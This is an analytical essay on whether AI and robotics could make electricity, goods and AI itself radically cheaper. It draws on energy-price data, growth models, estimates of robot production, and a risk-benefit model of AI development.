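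The cost of chips per calculation falls quickly, but Altman's convergence depends on the cost of hardware per watt of electricity it uses, which seems to be rising. Cheaper calculations are therefore no reason to expect a 13-fold fall within a few years. Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt is for Nvidia's GB200 systems. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates $41 billion for a campus with the later GB300, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Foxconn's figure for the newer Vera Rubin is $47 billion. The three estimates use different methods, so the trend is only suggestive, but it shows no sign of convergence.

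Newer chips cost more per watt but do far more computing with each watt. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the hardware cost per task falls just as fast, each task will become ten times cheaper every year, while electricity will remain 7% of the task's cost. Altman could therefore be right that intelligence will become extremely cheap but wrong that its cost will approach that of electricity.

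Because electricity is a small share of a data centre's costs, cheap energy would also do little to make AI cheaper. If electricity became ten times cheaper, the cost of running Epoch AI's data centre would fall by about 6%. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* similarly finds that construction and hardware explain nearly all of the difference in data centre costs between the two countries, and electricity explains very little.

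For the same reason, data centre owners can tolerate expensive power. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. An owner in a hurry will therefore pay prices that a household or an aluminium smelter could not afford.

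### What has happened to electricity prices

The average US residential electricity price rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026). Berkeley Lab figures reported by Utility Dive (2026) show that the average price across all customers rose by 2.6% in real terms in 2025, which was nearly all of the 3% real increase since 2019.

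These changes are modest, but they are in the wrong direction for a tenfold fall by the end of 2039. That target is for electricity from new power plants, whose cost can fall while bills rise. But the Rhodium Group, a research firm, finds that American wind and solar costs have stopped falling because of supply problems, higher interest rates and the early end of federal tax credits.

AI is only one of several reasons for the rise in electricity prices. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also list replacing and strengthening old power lines, the cost of storms and wildfires, and changes in the price of natural gas. The mix differs by region. Prices rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland between 2019 and 2025 but fell in real terms in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada. Google, which builds data centres, supported this review through its charitable arm, but other researchers have reached similar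 conclusions.

*Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, finds that prices have tended to fall in states where electricity use grew, and that a large data centre presence does not appear to change this pattern. This is probably because power lines and power stations cost about the same however much electricity people use. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 20 million megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour carries $50 of that cost. If a data centre adds 5 million megawatt-hours and the grid has enough spare capacity to supply them, the figure falls to $40.

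This argument depends on spare capacity. Where there is none, the data centre needs new lines and power stations, which may cost more than the old ones. Low prices may also be partly a cause of growth in a state's demand, because companies that use a lot of electricity prefer to build where it is cheap. The pattern between states is good evidence that growth in demand need not raise prices, but weaker evidence about what happens when demand grows faster than suppliers can add capacity.

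The clearest signs of an AI effect come from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people between Illinois and New Jersey. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available during peak demand. The price was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 and $270 for the following year. In the next two auctions it hit the cap of about $330. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the $270 auction without data centres' demand and attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centres.

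The rise from $29 to $330 adds about $12.50 to the cost of a megawatt-hour for a customer whose use never varies. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a month, slightly more than it would save if solar panels were free. Households whose use is concentrated at peak times could pay more. The monitor's calculation applies only while the supply of power stations stays the same. High prices should eventually attract new stations, which is how the auction is supposed to work.

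Builders are struggling to respond quickly. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and The Information reports that long waits have allowed the manufacturer GE Vernova to raise its prices. Grid connections and permits can take several years, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes in an earlier draft. Some developers plan to generate their own power from gas instead, but the IEA calculates that such a data centre needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* attributes higher bills to such delays rather than to the data centres, and recommends faster connections for everyone. Faster connections would help, but the delays would matter much less if demand were not growing so fast.

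Electricity traders in Texas expect supply to keep up with demand. In March 2026, according to the IEA, contracts for future delivery had roughly flat prices through 2030, even though data centres are growing quickly there. Texas has been adding solar, wind and battery capacity rapidly, and traders may doubt that all the planned data centres will open. But contracts for distant years trade too little to be a reliable forecast.

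AI still uses only a few per cent of American electricity, but the power needs of data centres have been roughly doubling every year, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts of their future electricity use differ enormously. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of new data centres by 2032, which would use about 1,100 million megawatt-hours a year if they ran at 70% of capacity. The IEA's central projection for all the world's data centres in 2030 is 950 million megawatt-hours. The effect of AI on electricity prices depends on which forecast is closer to the truth.

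### Does the whole economy have a bottleneck?

The cost-share rule also applies to a household's total spending. Suppose a family works 20 hours a week to pay for manufactured goods and 20 hours to pay for care, such as nursing and childcare. If factories become ten times more productive and carers do not, the goods take 2 hours of work and the care still takes 20, so the family needs to work 22 hours instead of 40. Care rises from half of the family's spending to 91%. If factories became ten times more productive again, the family would save only another 1.8 hours.

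The economist William Baumol described this process, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. His best-known example was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. The "disease" is a side effect of progress, and the family in the example is much better off than before. But progress in one part of the economy matters less and less as spending moves to the rest.

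Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) built this idea into a model of AI and growth. In their model, the economy needs many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. Because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, automated tasks shrink as a share of spending as they become cheap and plentiful. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Even very rapid progress in most tasks can produce fairly ordinary growth as long as people still have to do some tasks.

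Other models allow machines to do everything. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) surveys this literature and cites Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek on when extensive automation would change economic growth and workers' share of income. If machines can replace people in every task, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and an economy can grow by building more machines. Ruan also cites a 2026 paper by Charles Jones that contrasts a future of explosive growth with one limited by bottlenecks.

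*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) covers both possibilities in one model. Output requires physical capital (machines and buildings) and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. If the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is below 1, AI remains a tool and human work limits growth. Output rises, but AI's share of income shrinks towards zero as AI becomes plentiful. If the elasticity is above 1, AI can do all the essential cognitive work by itself, and people's share of income falls towards zero.

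So the two sides differ on whether people will remain necessary for any essential task. If production needs every task in fixed proportions, automating 90% of costs for free makes output ten times cheaper. Automating 99% makes it a hundred times cheaper, and automating everything removes the limit on how much cheaper it can get. Two economists could therefore agree that AI will do 95% of today's work and still expect very different economies, because they disagree about what will happen to the other 5%.

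Full automation would not make everything free even in the model of Growiec and colleagues. They assume that physical capital and cognitive work cannot easily replace each other, so once cognitive work is plentiful, the supply of computers and robots limits growth, and most income goes to their owners. In rich countries, labour receives roughly 60% of national income. If that labour became free and nothing else changed, the cost-share rule implies that the average product would still cost about 40% of what it does now. The price could fall further because machines are also made with labour, so they would get cheaper too.

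The bottleneck models seem a better guide to the 2030s, because even a small gap in automation can leave a bottleneck. It would be enough for robots to lag behind software by ten years, or for the law to require a human signature on every building plan. The models of full automation are more useful for asking what could happen eventually. Past automation never removed the need for people, but that doesn't settle whether AI will, because no earlier machine could learn most kinds of intellectual work.

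### Land and other things nobody can make more of

Automation cannot produce more of some goods. Ruan lists land, minerals, human attention and positional goods among the things that may stay scarce. A positional good is valuable partly because other people don't have it, such as a front-row seat or a place at a famous university. If everyone became ten times richer, the number of front-row seats would stay the same, and their price would probably rise about tenfold.

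Housing combines land with things that robots could make. Suppose a house costs $400,000, with $240,000 going to the building and $160,000 to the land. If construction became ten times cheaper and the price of land stayed the same, the house would cost $184,000, a fall of 54%. But buyers would then have more money to bid for land. If they all still spent $400,000, the same plot would cost $376,000 and the total price would not fall at all.

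The outcome would probably be somewhere in between, depending on how far builders could substitute construction for land. They can do this by putting up ten storeys instead of two, so a city that allowed taller buildings would get much more of the benefit. Where planning rules forbid them, most of the saving could go to existing landowners.

### Using more because it is cheap

People also respond to lower prices by using more, which economists call the rebound effect. Light is an extreme example. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that its price in Britain fell more than 3,000-fold over two centuries, while the average person's use of it rose 6,500-fold. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled in real terms. People were far better off, with bright homes and streets instead of a few candles, but their spending alone would not have shown that the price had fallen.

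AI shows the same effect over a much shorter time. According to the IEA, the electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while the energy used per task was falling at least tenfold a year. If the fall was exactly tenfold, AI use grew to the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Much of the growth came from more demanding uses, such as video and agents that work by themselves for long periods, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

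People still benefit from a lower price when rebound occurs, because they get more of what they want. Rebound matters for abundance when the extra use requires something scarce. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if enough companies adopted them, but that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% in the same year. The world might therefore need as much energy as it would without AI, or slightly more.

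## Could AI and robots make costs fall faster than before?

Every probability calculated so far is based on the past speed of progress, but some forecasters expect AI to change that speed. They have two main arguments. AI could do far more research than people can, which would make each technology improve faster. Robots could also build more robots and factories, so manufacturers would gain decades of experience in a few years.

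### More research, faster progress?

The research argument has three premises: AI multiplies the amount of research, more research produces more discoveries, and discoveries lower costs. The first is the easiest to accept, because AI already proves theorems and writes software, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

More research may not bring proportionally more discoveries, because discoveries tend to get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, which means that progress per researcher had fallen by about 7% a year. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was not growing any faster.

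In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the same problem as an elasticity, the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. Progress accelerates by itself only if this elasticity is greater than 1. They note that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

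This does not make the argument for AI hopeless. Research effort grew slowly in the past, and a sudden jump could outrun the decline in research productivity for a while. Suppose research productivity in some technology normally falls by 6.8% a year, as in chips, and research effort normally grows just enough to make up for it. AI then makes the effort m times larger than it would have been, and keeps it there for T years. If productivity depends on how many discoveries people have already made, costs fall faster than normal by an average factor of

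ln(1 + m × (e^(0.068T) − 1)) / (0.068T)

With ten times the effort for ten years, progress is on average about 3.5 times faster than normal. It is ten times faster at the start, but researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, and by the tenth year it is only 1.8 times faster. This result assumes that ten times the effort initially yields ten times the discoveries. If duplicated work limits the initial gain to about threefold, the average factor is a little over 2.

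Both discoveries and experience lower costs, and experience accounted for about half the fall in the Second World War data. If research is responsible for half of a technology's progress and AI makes that half 3.5 times faster, overall progress becomes 2.25 times faster.

### Steps that thinking cannot shorten

Research also includes a lot of waiting. Suppose a new reactor takes three years to design, four to license and six to build, and then runs for two years before its faults become clear. If AI did all the design work instantly, the cycle would shrink from 15 years to 12, so reactors would improve only 1.25 times as fast.

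A solar cell factory might spend 20 days analysing results and planning a change, then 5 days testing it. Instant analysis would cut that cycle from 25 days to 5. So AI could help most with products that already improve quickly, and widen the gap between solar panels and nuclear reactors.

Some tests are slow because they measure what happens over many years. A month of testing can't establish for certain that a solar panel will last 30 years, and a drug for a slowly progressing disease may need years of trials. Engineers already use heat and humidity to speed up ageing tests, and AI could improve both these tests and simulations of ageing. Permits depend on laws and officials, so AI could speed up the paperwork without shortening a public consultation.

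AI can still help with slow trials by making fewer of them fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better choices about which drugs to test raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, developers would test half as many drugs in humans for each one approved, even if every trial took as long as before. Raising the success rate seems a more promising route to cheaper medicine than speeding up trials.

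### The acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the number by which AI would multiply a technology's historical drift, which measures how fast its cost has declined. A factor of 2 would turn a drift of −0.10 into −0.20. If we express claims about AI as acceleration factors, we can compare them and add them to the probability method.

The table repeats the earlier worked example (drift −0.10, volatility 0.15, 30 yearly changes) with different acceleration factors. The last column includes the larger correction for surprises that come in runs.

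| Acceleration factor | Median cost in ten years | Chance of a tenfold fall | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% of today's | 0.9% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 5% | 90% | 83% |

Small differences in the factor change the odds a lot. Someone who expects AI to double the rate of progress should give a tenfold fall about a 30% chance, while someone who expects AI to triple the rate should be fairly confident of one. The probabilities for high factors are slightly too high, because multiplying the drift also multiplies any error in its estimate. Correcting for this lowers the 90% figure to about 77%.

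A modest acceleration in the decline of solar costs would be enough to make Altman's "wildly abundant" energy likely, if that means a tenfold fall in generating cost by the end of 2039. If costs fall 1.5 times as fast as Way and colleagues estimate, the chance rises from about 12% to nearly 60%, and if they fall twice as fast, it rises to about 94%. Applying the same speedups to the slower decline that Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast gives chances of 17% and 50%. These figures still exclude the cost of storage and power lines.

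Most other products would need much larger factors.

| Product | Historical yearly change in real cost | Factor needed for a median tenfold fall in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | −12% | 1.9 |
| Solar modules | −10% | 2.2 |
| Wind turbines | −4% | 5.6 |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | 11 |
| Coal | About 0 | None |
| Crude oil | +1% | None |

Multiplying coal's rate of price decline by any factor has no effect, because that rate is zero. Oil's price has trended upward, so speeding up the trend would make it rise faster. AI would have to start a new trend for these products, as electrolysis did for aluminium after 1886. It might, but the forecaster needs to name a process that could get cheaper, not just claim that AI speeds everything up. The same is true of any part of a product whose cost has stayed flat, such as the installation of wind turbines.

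### Robots that build robots

The argument about robots relies less on new ideas. Today a company that buys more machines also needs more people to run them, and it takes about twenty years to raise a new worker. If robots can do the work, factories can build them along with the other machines, and output can grow as fast as the whole system of robots, machines and factories can copy itself.

*The industrial explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought (2025), describes how AI and robots could speed up physical production in three stages. First, AI would direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and with present technology the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Much later, machines that build things atom by atom might copy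 themselves in days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits set by natural resources.

Growth would reach the limits quickly. A one-tonne machine whose total mass doubled every week would pass 21 billion tonnes in roughly eight months. That is about what the world now extracts each year in metals, minerals and fuels. In a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposes living machines instead, because fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they start from ready-made food and don't have to make computer chips.

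The yearly doubling has better support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates it from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machinery. Binder removes human workers, adds the robots and chips that would replace them, and uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest the system could grow. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time somewhat, but it stays well under two years. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the rate would barely change, because they are a small part of total output.

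The calculation makes a large assumption that AI can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also run robots, since remote work already includes hard problems of control and spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's publications, describes a recent test of how far AI still has to go. In November 2026, Epoch's staff tried six models on real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

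Binder answers several objections. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so output could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short. Mining is only about 1% of output, so poorer ore would slow growth very little. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Strict rules in one place would push factories elsewhere. A Forethought interview with Binder gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation.

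The answer about labour is the weakest of these, because an accountant whose work is automated can't immediately repair a chip-making machine, and the tasks that resist automation may be the ones that need rare skills. Still, the answer shows that a few unautomated tasks need not stop growth at once, which the bottleneck models can obscure.

### Why prices could rise first

Output can grow fast without goods becoming cheap. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Growiec and colleagues add that a shortage of robots might benefit manual workers for a time, since manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work.

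High interest rates could keep prices high for longer. An investor who can double a stock of machines in a year has little reason to build a solar farm that returns 7%. At a discount rate of 100%, electricity from the hypothetical farm described earlier would cost about $508 per megawatt-hour, compared with $48 at 7%. Even if the farm cost a tenth as much to build and run, its electricity would cost about $51 at the 100% rate. Households would get cheap power only when machine owners had run out of better uses for it, or when a government reserved some for households.

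Electricity generation would also be slow to expand because it needs so much equipment. Binder estimates that it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the necessary AI arrived at the end of 2028, generation would reach four times today's level by the end of 2034, ignoring any growth before 2029. With one- or two-year doublings after that, it would reach ten times today's level in 2036 or 2037. Altman's forecast could therefore be right about the amount of energy but wrong about its cost.

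Binder agrees that abundance would not be instant. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which Binder thinks is possible within a decade or so of full automation. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but people might still have to pay for food and electricity, as wealthy Americans do now.

### A thousandfold increase in ten years

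Robots could also lower costs through the experience curve. At a learning rate of 20%, a tenfold fall in cost requires cumulative production to increase roughly a thousandfold. For that to happen in ten years, cumulative production has to grow by 99.5% a year, which is almost exactly one doubling. Binder's calculation uses that rate, but it gives the required result only for products with a short history.

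In the earlier example of steel, all the steel ever made equals about 40 years of current output. If output doubled every year for a decade, cumulative production would grow only 52-fold, and the cost would fall by about 72%. By the end of the decade, the world would be making over 230 tonnes of steel per person each year. Even at the physical minimum of 2.4 megawatt-hours per tonne, this would take more than 25 times all the energy the world uses now. A thousandfold increase in cumulative production over the same decade would require output to grow by 176% a year, to about 25,000 times today's level.

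Solar panels have a shorter history and a higher learning rate. If their cost falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, a tenfold fall requires about 450 times the cumulative production so far. The world has made roughly 3 terawatts of panels, so the total would have to reach about 1,350 terawatts. Those panels would produce around 200 terawatts on average, ten times humanity's present energy use. Experience alone could therefore make panels that cheap only if the world wanted far more energy than it does now.

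AI might also learn more from each unit than people do. If it learned ten times as much from every robot or panel from now on, costs would fall as if future production were ten times as large. For a new product, that would add about 3.3 doublings of production, which cuts cost by 52% at a learning rate of 20%. This gain would happen only once, and cost would then continue to fall by 20% with each doubling.

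### How fast can factories make robots?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from actual factory output. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, with humanoid output doubling every six months and arm output every eight years. They don't trust the humanoid trend much, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

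They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. In the most comparable past shocks, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, the annual growth multiplier for output became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. American fighter plane production, for example, had been multiplying by 1.25 each year and began multiplying by 2.8. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, but the industry took four years to build even with wartime money and urgency.

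A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. World output of these gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used them. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Reaching more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

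Binder's estimate of "tens of millions" within a few years is higher, but it rests on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. They leave out robots that help build robots, which they expect to matter after the first few waves of production. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to the first three years than to the next ten.

Entry-level four-legged robots from China already sell for about $1,600, and Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers have cut prices by more than 90% relative to the American company Boston Dynamics. That figure compares different makers and partly different machines, so it isn't a measure of how much one product's cost fell over time. Some of the gap may also come from Chinese manufacturers accepting lower margins.

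Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and computing. But even a robot that worked a quarter as fast and only half the time would pay for itself in about 48 weeks. The main obstacle now is capability rather than hardware price, since most humanoids still can't do much useful work.

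### The price of AI itself

The price of AI is the clearest example of a cost that is already falling fast enough for radical abundance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a 75% score on a hard science exam. In early 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with a version of OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

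The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of ability, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. They calculate that AI has become cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries, a figure that appears to be a ratio of drifts.

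Other researchers measure the price differently and find slower falls.

| What researchers measured | Yearly change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | −92% | Since 2023 |
| List price at fixed capability, weighted by use | −71% | February 2024 to October 2026 |
| List price at fixed capability, Zhu's index | −40% | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Average price that buyers paid | −17% | February 2024 to October 2026 |

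The 71% and 17% figures come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). They differ because buyers keep moving to more capable models, while the price of any one model hardly changes after release. The 40% figure comes from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which gave it with wide uncertainty and found no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's data also did not establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. That test covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so it can't refute the 13-fold figure.

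The 13-fold rate is right for a buyer who has a fixed task and can switch to whatever model is cheapest, but it is too high for the market as a whole. Prices may also understate costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how much slower the fall would look after adding the losses that investors cover, but this can't be calculated from the published price series.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the underlying computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They warn that much useful work may need newer models that use far more computing, so the average bill could fall much less.

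These falls are very fast, but they are not yet evidence that AI speeds up progress in the technologies it is used to develop. Roodman and Bye find rougher evidence of the same rate as far back as late 2021, when AI contributed little to AI research. Hardware has improved at a more familiar pace. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, so the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 33% a year over nine years.

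Better algorithms have also depended on more hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the system account for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for only about 2.6. If that is right, researchers would have made much less progress without new chips, however good their ideas.

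Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI now speeds up its own development. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since companies introduced coding agents. That figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon. If it did, the supply of cheap thinking would grow even faster, but building the reactor in the earlier example would still require a licence and concrete.

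### From a better design to a cheaper product

The strongest evidence that AI multiplies research effort comes from mathematics. The results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. These are real discoveries on problems that experts had failed to solve. Mathematics is also the field with the fewest physical steps. A computer can check a formal proof for very little money, and a correct proof needs no further work.

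Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Testing, review and decisions about what to build presumably account for much of the difference between activity and releases. A forecaster should expect at least as much of the gain to be lost in industries that also depend on raw materials and construction.

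In materials research, it can be hard even to count discoveries. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 380,000 as stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Also in 2023, researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none was a new material.

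In a third and worse case, the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that scientists with AI tools had discovered 44% more materials. MIT, where its author was a student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data, so the paper should not be used as evidence for either side. The other two disputes concern systems from 2023. Today's models are far more capable, so those disputes are weak evidence about what AI can do now, but they are better evidence that the number of predicted materials is a poor guide to cost.

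Even after a genuine discovery, manufacturers need a cheap way to make the material. In 1980, John Goodenough's group described the cathode material later used in the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, which Sony began selling in 1991. Most of the fall in their price came after that, as factories grew.

Fusion researchers have used AI on working machines. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a system that controlled the magnets of a tokamak and held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used AI at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. Good control could make a power plant more reliable. If the tenth magnetic plant in Böhnlein and colleagues' projections ran 90% of the time instead of 75%, its electricity would cost about $98 per megawatt-hour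 instead of $115. That would be a valuable improvement, but the plant would still need the same magnets, buildings and turbines.

This evidence supports a fairly high acceleration factor for work whose output is a file, such as a proof, a program or a chip layout. None of these cases yet shows a factor above 1 for delivered physical goods. That is unsurprising, because the most capable models are only months old and a factory takes longer than that to build.

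### What would show acceleration early?

Detecting an acceleration from cost data alone would take years. In the worked example, where yearly volatility is 0.15, a doubled drift would take about 13 years to differ from the original by two standard deviations. A tripled drift would take two or three years. If volatility were 0.10, a doubled drift would take between four and five years.

Tracking many technologies at once would make it much easier to detect whether costs are falling faster. If ten technologies like the one in the example had unrelated surprises, averaging them would reveal a doubled drift in about a year. It would take longer in practice because real technologies are affected by the same interest rates, subsidies and shortages, but a reader who follows 20 products will still learn more than one who follows only solar panels. The best products to track have long, steady records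 and little exposure to AI demand. Memory chips and gas turbines are poor choices because data centres directly affect their prices.

Some measurements should move before costs do:

- The time from a finished design to the first unit sold. If this doesn't shrink, AI has sped up only the design.
- Hours of human work per robot, panel or house, including work at suppliers.
- Output of precision reducers and machine tools, which would have to rise well before robots became common.
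- The growth of electricity generation. A doubling in four years means 19% a year, several times the usual rate.
- The price of a completed and checked task, which matters more to a buyer than the price of a test score.

Cunningham and colleagues add a list of measures for AI companies, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could publish most of this without revealing how their models work.

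Prices will be the hardest sign to interpret. If Binder is right, machinery, builders and materials would become more expensive at the start of an industrial explosion, as they would if a forecast of abundance failed. A steep rise in the output of machines along with their prices would distinguish a real explosion from an ordinary shortage.

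## Which arguments about AI strategy depend on abundance?

People use predictions of abundance to argue that we should build AI quickly, worry less about who owns it, expect rival countries to get along, and accept its electricity use. Some of these arguments hold only if costs fall tenfold within about ten years, while others require much less. A planner who thinks abundance is possible but unlikely by the claimed date needs to know which policies make sense regardless and which depend on it.

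### How much risk is abundance worth?

Advocates of speed argue that delaying AI's benefits would do more harm than the added risk of moving fast. In an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Marc Andreessen called developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation". The argument depends on the benefits being huge, on faster development bringing them sooner, and on the extra danger being small by comparison.

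The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to weigh the two sides. Society decides once whether to use a powerful AI. If it does, there is some chance that everyone dies immediately. If everyone survives, consumption grows faster than its usual 2% a year. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − (total wellbeing without AI) / (total wellbeing with AI)

where both totals run over all future years and discount later ones.

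The answer depends mostly on how much better off people are when they consume more. Jones starts from the finding that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. In one version of the model, a person's wellbeing in a given year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Wellbeing is 6 today and 6.9 after a tenfold rise in consumption, and can never exceed 7. In this version, an AI that raises growth to 10% a year is worth a risk of at most 4.9%. Even immediate infinite consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1%. In another version, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every tenfold rise adds the same amount, and the acceptable risk for 10% growth is about 35%.

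Consumption growing at 10% a year takes 23 years to rise tenfold. The table below applies Jones's method to radical abundance, where consumption per person rises tenfold in ten years and then grows by 2% a year. If abundance doesn't come, growth stays at 2%. In the last row, the same rise starts twenty years later, but society still takes the risk now.

| Prospect of abundance | Highest acceptable risk, if wellbeing levels off | If wellbeing rises with the logarithm |
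|---|---|---|
| Certain within ten years | 5.6% | 21% |
| 50% chance within ten years | 2.9% | 12% |
| 5% chance within ten years | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Certain, but twenty years late | 2.6% | 15% |

A planner who would accept a 3% risk of extinction for certain abundance should refuse the same risk for a 5% chance of abundance under either version. A twenty-year delay matters much less to this decision than a low probability of abundance.

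In practice, the choice is usually between using a system now and using it later. In the same model, postponing certain abundance by one year is as harmful as adding 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction now, or 0.4 points with logarithmic wellbeing. If abundance has only a 5% chance, the figures are about 0.01 and 0.03 points. A one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would therefore be worth it even to someone sure of abundance. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and if one company pauses, another may just take the lead. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error, found that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

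Poorer people have more to gain from abundance, but only if it reaches them. In the version where wellbeing levels off, someone who consumes half the American average should then accept a risk of up to 11% for guaranteed abundance, twice the figure for the average American.

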